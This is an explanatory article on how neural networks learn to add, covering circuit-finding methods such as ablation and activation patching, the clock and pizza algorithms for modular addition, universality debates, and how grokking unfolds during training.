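# How addition circuits form, grow and connect to other circuits in neural networks

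## What an addition circuit is, and what it means for one to form, grow or connect

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the layout and the training data, and training sets the weights. Networks trained on arithmetic, and language models trained on ordinary text, learn to answer sums such as 6+8 correctly although nobody programmed them to add. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute by examining their internal parts, have traced this ability to particular groups of those parts. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. An addition circuit takes representations of two or more numbers and produces a representation of their sum.

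Addition is the usual test case because the right answer is always known, so experimenters can generate any number of questions and mark the answers automatically. They can also list the sub-steps and look for each one separately inside the network. For 6+8, the units digit is 4, a ten carries, and the result is even and lies between 10 and 20. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) adds that arithmetic offers a way to tell whether a network gets sums right by a general method or by memorising them. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns of "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and success on those gives a misleading impression of how hard other tasks will be.

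### How a transformer processes "6+8="

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "6+8=" has four tokens: 6, +, 8 and =. Longer numbers can also be single tokens. Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta, has one for every whole number up to 1,000. An embedding table then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer to add, using vectors with 128 entries. Vectors in large models have thousands.

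From here on, each of the four positions has a running vector called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. A part of a circuit in an early layer can therefore supply a value to a part many layers later without the layers in between having to pass it on.

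The vector at "=" initially contains no information about the 6 or the 8. Attention heads move that information there. A head computes a query from the vector at "=" and a key from the vector at each position so far, then scores how well the query matches each key. It turns the scores into weights that total 1 and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at "=". Separate weight matrices determine which positions the head attends to and what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call these the head's query-key and output-value circuits.

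An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries in that position's vector, applies a non-linear function to get its activation, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. Nikankin and colleagues found that in Llama3-8B, a few heads carry the operands and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLP layers raise the score of the right answer. A final matrix computes these scores, called logits, from the final vector at the last position, with one logit for each token in the vocabulary. If "14" has the highest logit, the network outputs 14.

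None of this works at the start of training, when the weights are random. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right token. If that token is "14", the loss is 0.69 when the network gives it a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when it gives it 99%. Many training set-ups add weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero, so large weights persist only where they keep lowering the loss. Researchers save copies of all the weights at different steps, called checkpoints, so they can repeat an experiment at step 1,000 and step 5,000 and see what changed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares this approach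 to embryology, as opposed to studying the anatomy of the finished organism.

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising training examples to answering unseen ones correctly. A network that groks may answer its training sums correctly long before it can answer sums held out of training.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it, so after "A B … A" it raises the predicted probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token's position, which token came before, so induction heads appear only in networks with at least two attention layers.

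### What it takes to establish a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of a network, where the nodes are heads, MLP layers or neurons and the edges are the connections between them through the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the word in this sense for 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It is easy to pick out a subgraph, but showing that it performs the task requires intervening on the network.

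Ablation means disabling a component and measuring what the network can no longer do. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. They therefore replaced the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average preserves whatever is the same in all the prompts and removes what varies, which in a set of sums is the operands.

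Activation patching is more exact because it replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. For example, to test whether one head carries the first operand to "=", we can run the network on "3+4=", save that head's output, and then use it to overwrite the head's output in a run on "6+8=". If the head does carry the first operand, the later layers now have 3 and 8 to work with, and the answer changes from 14 to 11. An answer of 11 is much better evidence than a merely wrong answer, because it shows what the head carries.

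The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting a value from "3+4=" into the run on "6+8=" tests whether the head is necessary for 14. The reverse patch tests whether the head is sufficient to bring 14 back. In this example it fails, because the later layers receive 6 and 4 and the answer is 10. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that testing components one at a time for sufficiency misses those that a result needs together, while testing them one at a time for necessity misses those that are each enough on their own. Real networks contain both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that take over when the usual heads are disabled, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

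For a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour survives. Nikankin and colleagues compute this faithfulness as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(empty)) / (NL(M) − NL(empty))

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, c is the circuit, M is the entire network, and "empty" means that every component is ablated. Take some invented figures for "6+8=". The intact network ranks 14 first, so NL(M) is 1. With everything ablated, 14 has a logit of 8 and the top token has 20, so NL(empty) is 0.4. With only the circuit running, 14 has 18.8 against a top logit of 20, so NL(c) is 0.94. Faithfulness is then (0.94 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9.

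The arithmetic circuit of Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average over the four operators, which Nikankin and colleagues read as 96% of the model's performance. That reading warrants some caution, because the circuit in the invented example scored 0.9 and still gave the wrong answer when another token had the top logit. A high faithfulness score also shows only that the circuit is sufficient for the task. *Query Circuits* (2025) explains that testing whether it is necessary means ablating it and checking that the rest of the network cannot do the task. Sharkey and colleagues add that the score depends on the ablation method, and that a circuit can fit the average over a set of prompts while fitting individual prompts badly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure returns one circuit per task, which assumes that the network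 has only one mechanism for it.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 candidates. Only the probes at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, did this with high accuracy. These results show where the answer can be read, but not whether later parts of the network depend on it, because a probe is separate from the network and finds any pattern that correlates with its target.

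A linear probe can find a sum that the network never computed. If a vector holds 6 as a magnitude along one direction and 8 as a magnitude along another, a linear regression can add the two magnitudes and output 14, even though the network has added nothing. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Probes recover a circle of twelve months at the position of the month's name across the layers, but the model does not appear to use this circle to add. It combines the month and the offset at the last position in layer 18, and probes find no reliable circle at that position until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers patched the relevant activity from "6+8="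 into a month question, the model answered February, the 14th month counting from January, about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly.

### Formation, growth, integration and reuse

Formation is the period of training in which a circuit goes from having no effect on the output to performing the computation. One way to find when this happens is to ablate the same components at successive checkpoints and note when this starts to lower accuracy. If the ablation doesn't lower accuracy at an early checkpoint, those components were not yet contributing, but the network may have been adding in some other way.

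A circuit grows when it starts to handle cases it did not cover before, such as carries or larger numbers. For example, a circuit that handles 6+3 may fail on 6+8, which needs a carry. If the same components learn to handle carries with more training, the circuit has grown. If new components handle every sum with a carry instead, a second circuit has formed, and the model can still answer 6+8 correctly after the old components are ablated.

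Integration is a change during training that makes one circuit's output an input to another, so that together they can do a task that neither can do alone. For example, in "c=8, 6+c=", a circuit that retrieves the value of c can supply the second number that an addition circuit needs.

Reuse means that a trained network uses the same components, in the same role, for more than one task. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that take part in plain sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence of reuse, but it doesn't show how the reuse developed. The adder may have formed first and been connected to the calendar tasks later, or all of it may have developed together.

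These definitions are harder to apply when two circuits share neurons but pass nothing to each other. In Llama3-8B, roughly 45% of the neurons most important to an arithmetic operator are important to that operator alone, so the rest are also important to at least one other. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 could in principle help with both addition and subtraction. That would be reuse but not integration, because the subtraction would not use a sum as input.

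Even reuse becomes doubtful when the units of a circuit are large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for addition and five other tasks from five language models. With whole heads and MLP layers as the units, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with the other. With single neurons as the units, circuits overlapped only between closely related tasks. A shared MLP layer is therefore very weak evidence of a connection. Elhage and colleagues observe that two components can add to the same residual stream without interacting if they use different directions in it. The test for a connection is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced. Researchers change one component's output only as it reaches one other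 component, then see whether the result changes to match.

A lookup table that gives correct sums is a less clear case, but it is not an addition circuit, because it treats each pair of operands as a single item instead of taking the two numbers as separate inputs. The network of Exoo and colleagues, for example, does addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap round at 59 as hours do at 12 on a clock. There are only 3,481 possible pairs of operands, so a network could memorise the sum for every pair and never be wrong. But its entry for 6 and 8 would not help it add 6 and 9. Filling such a table is therefore not the formation of an addition circuit, and adding an entry is not growth.

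Withholding pairs of numbers from training helps show whether a network has learned to add or has only memorized sums. Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the pairs, and the finished network, which adds using angles on circles, got 99.4% of those sums right. Networks trained on less than about a quarter of the pairs did not reach that stage within 30,000 steps. Researchers cannot withhold sums as cleanly from a language model trained on web text, so the evidence has to come from inside the model. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the operands or the result. Each of these neurons covers many sums, and a collection of them that produces correct totals counts as an addition circuit, even if it is untidy.

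A network may also be able to add and to retrieve variables, but not to add the variables it retrieves. Exoo and colleagues saw something close to this in a network trained on plain sums mixed with sums such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, c+19". By about step 5,000 the network was nearly perfect on plain sums, and a probe of the activity at an assigned number could identify the variable it belonged to in about 80% of cases. Yet in a sum with one variable, the last position still drew only on the operand written as a number, and accuracy on such sums rose sharply only between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The addition circuit had formed well before it received any retrieved values. However, retrieval was only partly in place, and the training data had no questions of the form "c=1, c=?" that would have tested it separately. A network that passed such a test and solved plain sums, but still failed on c+19,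 would have formed both circuits without integrating them.

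## How small networks add modulo a number

The most detailed accounts of addition circuits come from small networks that add modulo a fixed number p. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p−1, and the answer is the remainder when a+b is divided by p, so with p=7, 5+4 gives 2. Every answer is a single token, and there is no carrying between digits. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. The network grokked, and the researchers used its final weights to work out how it adds.

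### Adding angles on a circle

The embedding table places each number on several circles. On each circle, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores this position as the cosine and sine of the angle, a pair called a Fourier feature of n. Counting from 0 to p goes round the circle once when k=1 and twice when k=2, so the k=2 feature has a period of p/2.

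Adding angles handles the wrapping automatically, because two sums that differ by p land on the same point. But the network has only cosines and sines to work with, so it needs the angle-addition identities from trigonometry. Writing w for 2πk/p, these are

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

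cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise, provided p is prime. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every question, so they can sit in the output weights, and the step is an ordinary weighted sum. The network does all of this for several frequencies and adds the results, so the logit of c is roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), summed over the frequencies k,

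with a separate coefficient for each frequency in the trained network.

For example, 5+4 modulo 7 is 2. With k=1, each step round the circle is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. In coordinates, 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. The candidates score as follows.

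| Candidate c | k=1 | k=2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k=1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers, 1 and 3. With both frequencies, the margin is 1.60. Doubling the k=1 scores would have raised the margin only to 0.75. Adding the second frequency increases it more because that frequency puts the numbers in a different order round the circle, so 1 and 3 are no longer next to 2. The new neighbours, 5 and 6, had low scores on the first circle. Adding k=3 as well gives the right answer a score of 3 and all the others a score of −0.5.

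Using several frequencies matters even more when p is large. Modulo 113, any single frequency leaves two wrong answers with a score of 0.998, because changing k only reorders the same 113 points. For k=14, those answers are 8 away from the right one. For k=35, the same two answers score −0.990. The network of Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

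### How a transformer multiplies, and how well the account fits

The identities call for products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and most of a transformer's operations are weighted sums. An attention head can multiply, however, because it scales the information it copies by an attention weight that itself depends on the input. In this network, the weight on a was close to ½ + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave of a single frequency, and the weight on b was what remained. If v(a) and v(b) are the vectors the head copies, its output is

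½(v(a) + v(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))(v(a) − v(b))

Multiplying out the second part yields terms such as g(a)v(b), a wave in a times a wave in b. Two of the four heads produced such products, for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mainly made the original waves larger, so the non-linear neurons of the MLP layer must compute the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

Nanda and colleagues checked the account at several points. A single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 MLP neurons. When they replaced each of those neurons with a formula containing only sines, cosines and their products at one frequency, the loss rose by 3%. The sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform worse than chance, while deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the remaining 5% apparently hurts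 performance. This last result is strong evidence for the account, because deleting everything else would normally have raised the loss if the account had missed part of the mechanism.

### Gromov's hand-built network

A modular adder's weights can also be written down without training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives formulas for them in an MLP with one hidden layer and no attention. Each input number selects one input weight per neuron, so the weights can follow a wave as the number changes. A neuron with frequency k has input weights cos(2πka/p + φ₁) for the first number, a, and cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) for the second, b. Its output weight to each candidate answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). The phases φ shift the waves sideways.

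The neuron adds its two inputs and squares the total. With A and B for the two angles, phases included, the square is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B)

Only the term cos(A+B) contains the sum of the two numbers. For 5+4 modulo 7, with k=1 and all phases at zero, the neuron's activation is 1.26, of which this term contributes −0.22, so a single neuron adds very poorly. Its output weight multiplies the whole activation by cos C, where C is the output angle, and cos(A+B)cos C contains ½cos(A+B−C). Gromov requires φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, so the phases cancel in this one term, which becomes ½cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), half the transformer's score.

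Each of the other terms still contains a random phase. When the output layer sums over N neurons that together cover all the frequencies, the useful terms add up to N/2 at the right answer and cancel at the wrong ones. The other terms partly cancel because their phases differ, and they add up to much less than N. Widening the layer adds neurons with the same frequencies but different phases, so the other terms cancel more completely and accuracy rises.

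Gromov then trained networks of this design and found periodic weights, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The trained networks closely match the hand-built version, but their phases are not independently random, so they need fewer neurons to reach the same accuracy.

The shape of the waves depends on the function each neuron applies to its total. Most networks use ReLU instead of squaring. ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Gromov's weights still work with ReLU but need a wider layer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks learn input weights closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. In hand-built networks tested over 40 random seeds, square waves were more accurate than cosines at every width with ReLU, while cosines were more accurate with squaring. This may be why earlier studies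 of squaring networks found smooth waves.

The construction also handles tasks that become addition after relabelling. For a² + b² modulo p, the weights use the angle of a² in place of the angle of a. Gromov could not find such weights for multiplication, though his networks learned it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied them, along with weights for sums of many terms. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer that multiplies is adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 2 is 3², so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If the numbers are arranged on the circle by exponent, the embedding uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. Multiplication had looked like a different algorithm that needed every frequency at once because, according to the paper, the network had been analysed with the wrong kind of Fourier transform.

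### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and asked what happens without input-dependent attention. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention weights so that the network could only average the embeddings of a and b. The embeddings still formed circles, but these networks used them differently.

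On the circle for k=1 modulo 7, the midpoint between the points for 5 and 4 is at 231.4°, inside the circle and 0.90 from the centre. Both 5+4 and 1+1 equal 2 modulo 7, but the midpoint for 1+1 is at 51.4°, exactly opposite. All pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". To find the answer, the network must determine which line the midpoint is on.

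It can do so by doubling the midpoint's angle. Twice 231.4° and twice 51.4° both come to 102.9° after removing full turns, and that is the position of 2. Doubling needs no multiplication of one input by another, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value. The resulting score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

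The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor makes the pizza unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For example, 5+4 and 6+3 both equal 2 modulo 7, but the midpoint of 6 and 3 is only 0.22 from the centre. With k=1, a clock gives the right answer a margin of 0.38 for both sums, while a pizza gives it 0.34 for 5+4 and only 0.08 for 6+3. Adding a second circle with k=2 largely fixes this, because 6 and 3 are close together on it, and the margin for 6+3 rises to 0.76. So the pizza needs several frequencies to handle nearly opposite numbers, a reason that does not apply to the clock.

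Zhong and colleagues used this difference to distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms by their logits. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle, falling to zero at particular values of a−b, and 91.4% with three circles. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a−b.

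A second test compared how the scores respond to small changes in each embedding. In a pizza, changing either embedding has the same effect because only their average matters, whereas in a clock, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two responses was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other network.

The researchers then varied the attention gradually from fixed to ordinary, and the trained networks switched from pizza to clock quite sharply. Wider networks switched at a setting closer to ordinary attention. Some networks seem to run a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the strict test for circularity, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

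They also confirmed the angle-doubling mainly by running all possible inputs through the MLP layer and examining the outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this treats the layer as a black box. It interprets the layer as computing a numerical integral to try to explain how the neurons double the angle.

### Whether all these networks learn one algorithm

If changing one setting can switch a network to a different algorithm, findings about one network may not apply to another. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested this hypothesis on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Each task uses a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set, where any combination can be undone.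 The numbers modulo p form a cyclic group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five items form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

Their account uses mathematical representations, which assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c is correct, because the matrices then cancel to the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

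The main evidence comes from a network trained on rearrangements of five items. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Removing the matrix product for the more important one, the four-dimensional "standard" representation, raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in seven groups, in both MLPs and transformers, with four random starts each. However, networks with different random starts varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. They concluded that networks learn the same general algorithm but implement it with different circuits.

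In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up for rearrangements of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort the inputs into cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, and a coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as all the rearrangements that put item 4 first. One type of neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement puts a particular item in a particular place. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on its coset, and the second also contributes one of these values. The two cancel exactly when the item ends up in that place, so if the neuron fires, the item is somewhere else. With five items there are 25 combinations of item and place, and neurons covering all of them can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

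Stander and colleagues base their argument on the finding that almost every neuron received only a few distinct input values, and that these values matched the cosets of some subgroup. They also tested the circuit's properties with interventions.

Much of the evidence for the other account also fits the coset account. Any quantity that depends only on which item goes in one particular place is a constant plus a combination of entries from the "standard" matrices, so a network full of coset neurons would also show the standard representation in its embeddings and logits. The accounts differ over what the hidden layer does, and the coset account is more specific about this. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the neurons contain information about the matrix product and that the network depends on it. But this information accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons for the standard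 representation, and they worked out how ReLU neurons could multiply in only the simplest, one-dimensional case.

But cosets cannot explain addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, its cyclic group has only trivial subgroups, so neurons have no useful cosets to detect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by loosening the definition of a coset. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a sum modulo a composite number into sums modulo smaller numbers. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, it is enough to find that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 in both.

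An approximate coset is a set of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. In the example modulo 7, a wave with k=1 centred on 2 is positive for 1, 2 and 3. A wave with k=2 centred on 2 is positive for 5, 2 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all find the answer by intersecting such sets, a method they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They prove that a first-layer neuron with sinusoidal weights of a single frequency fires only on an approximate coset.

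Their evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, a single wave for each operand fitted the inputs of most neurons very well. Neurons from a clock, a pizza and an MLP looked alike after the researchers reordered the numbers to match each frequency. In most settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. For addition modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, all the architectures tended to use frequencies that produce them.

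The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks followed such a curve. For 113 possible answers, its formula implies that four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer has a margin above 0.4 over every wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues' five networks used three to five frequencies. One-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding table are an exception, because the number of frequencies they learn is about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding table or a second hidden layer changes this. The formula also assumes that frequencies are drawn at random with equal probability, but networks trained modulo 66 preferred some frequencies over others.

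McCracken and colleagues compare their proposal to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which is the same method whichever data structure a program uses to store its list. In that sense the clock and the pizza can be one algorithm. They still compute it differently, and a pizza has trouble with 6+3 where a clock does not, so anyone who wants to predict a network's errors or patch its activations needs to know which one it uses. The abstraction also fits the later layers of deeper transformers less well. Single waves in a and b were not enough to describe those layers, so the researchers had to add terms in cos(w(a+b)).

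For groups other than the cyclic ones, McCracken and colleagues rely on the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues and conjecture that universality holds. The symmetry group of a regular 59-sided polygon would be a natural test because it contains reflections as well as rotations, which combine like addition modulo 59. Chughtai and colleagues have already reported that networks trained on this group fit the representation account.

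## How the modular addition circuit forms during training

The modular addition circuit that Nanda and colleagues studied took about 14,000 passes through the training data to form. The network fitted its training sums within the first 1,400 passes, but it got few unseen sums right for most of the remaining time. Researchers disagree about the cause of this delay, but they can test their explanations unusually well because they know the finished circuit in detail.

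### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn about 5 only from equations that contained 5. They trained on a random share of each table and tested on the rest.

Their best-known example is division modulo 97 with half of the equations in the training set. The network got nearly all of the training equations right in under 1,000 steps, but it needed almost a million steps to do as well on the held-out equations and showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000. This result is also relevant to addition, because division modulo a prime amounts to subtracting exponents. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data.

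The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, combining rearrangements of five items, the networks trained on 25% to 30% of the equations. Within that range, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so removing all five points would multiply it by between five and eight. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose more or less together.

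Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other settings the researchers tried. But they used no weight decay in the million-step run that made grokking famous, because they wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. Any explanation of grokking that relies on weight decay therefore has to account for that run.

### Following the circuit through training

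Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 for 40,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1. Each epoch, or pass through the training set, was a single training step because every step used all the training sums. The researchers already knew that the finished network adds with five frequencies, so they could measure how much those five contributed at earlier stages of training. They used two progress measures, quantities that track a circuit's development before it is visible in the network's accuracy.

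Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies contribute to its logits. To compute it, the researchers write the logits as a combination of waves in a and b. They keep the constant term and the waves that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for the five frequencies, and set everything else to zero. If restricted loss is low, the circuit can do the addition by itself.

To calculate excluded loss, the researchers do the opposite ablation. They delete the five frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five should barely affect them. A high excluded loss therefore means the network depends on the circuit even for sums it had once memorised.

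| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training loss barely changes, but the excluded loss rises, which means that the network is gradually switching from memorised answers to computed ones for the same sums. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly in this phase and more sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps only during cleanup.

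The circuit can grow gradually while accuracy jumps because accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. Suppose, with invented figures, that the memorised solution puts a wrong answer 10 points ahead of the right one on some unseen sum. The output stays wrong as the circuit's own margin for the right answer grows from 0 to 9, and becomes right once that margin exceeds the memorised error, whether because the circuit has grown or because the error has shrunk. If many unseen sums reach this point at about the same time, accuracy rises steeply. Nanda and colleagues found evidence that the memorised solution masks the circuit in this way. Keeping only the five frequencies in the partly trained network's logits made it more accurate.

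Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four more random starts and found the same three phases. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 every time, but circuit formation and cleanup ended at different times, and the researchers had no way to predict when. Restricted and excluded loss can't help, because computing them requires the frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes this as typical of progress measures, which researchers derive from a completed mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also tried computing excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value. This gave broadly similar curves, but choosing this measure still requires knowing that the network will add with waves.

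The boundary between circuit formation and cleanup may also be less clear than the table suggests. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) followed five networks learning addition modulo 31 and measured how widely the circuit was spread over the neurons every 50 epochs. The circuit became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay, as the ability to generalise developed, and not in a later phase. Nanda and colleagues saw concentration increase sharply during cleanup, but they measured it over frequencies rather than neurons, so the two results are compatible.

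### The circuit-efficiency explanation

The progress measures show the order of events, but they don't explain why a network that already gets every training sum right would develop a second solution. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer this with three premises:

- **Coexistence:** the task has a memorising solution and a generalising solution, and both get the training sums right.
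- **Efficiency:** the generalising solution produces equally large logits from a smaller weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- **Speed:** the network learns the generalising solution more slowly.

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by raising the logits of the right answers, which normally takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and they settle where the two effects balance. Suppose that giving the right answers a logit of 20 takes a weight norm of 40 with the memorising solution and 30 with the generalising one. Varma and colleagues treat weight decay as a penalty proportional to half the squared norm, which is 800 for the memorising solution and 450 for the generalising one. A network can therefore lower its total loss by moving from memorising to generalising, even if its training accuracy is already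 perfect. Memorisation still comes first because it is quicker to learn.

Varma and colleagues tested whether the three premises are enough to produce grokking by simulating two lookup tables, one that generalised and one that gave wrong answers on test inputs. Training could only strengthen or weaken each table. With all three premises in place, test loss fell after a delay. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay. This shows that the explanation is coherent, but not how a real network builds an adder, because the tables were fixed in advance.

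The theory also predicts how the amount of training data affects which circuit is more efficient. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to any sum added to the training set, so its weights need not change. A memorising circuit needs larger weights to store each new sum. Memorisation should therefore be the more efficient solution only below some critical training set size. This size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because stronger decay penalises both solutions in the same proportion.

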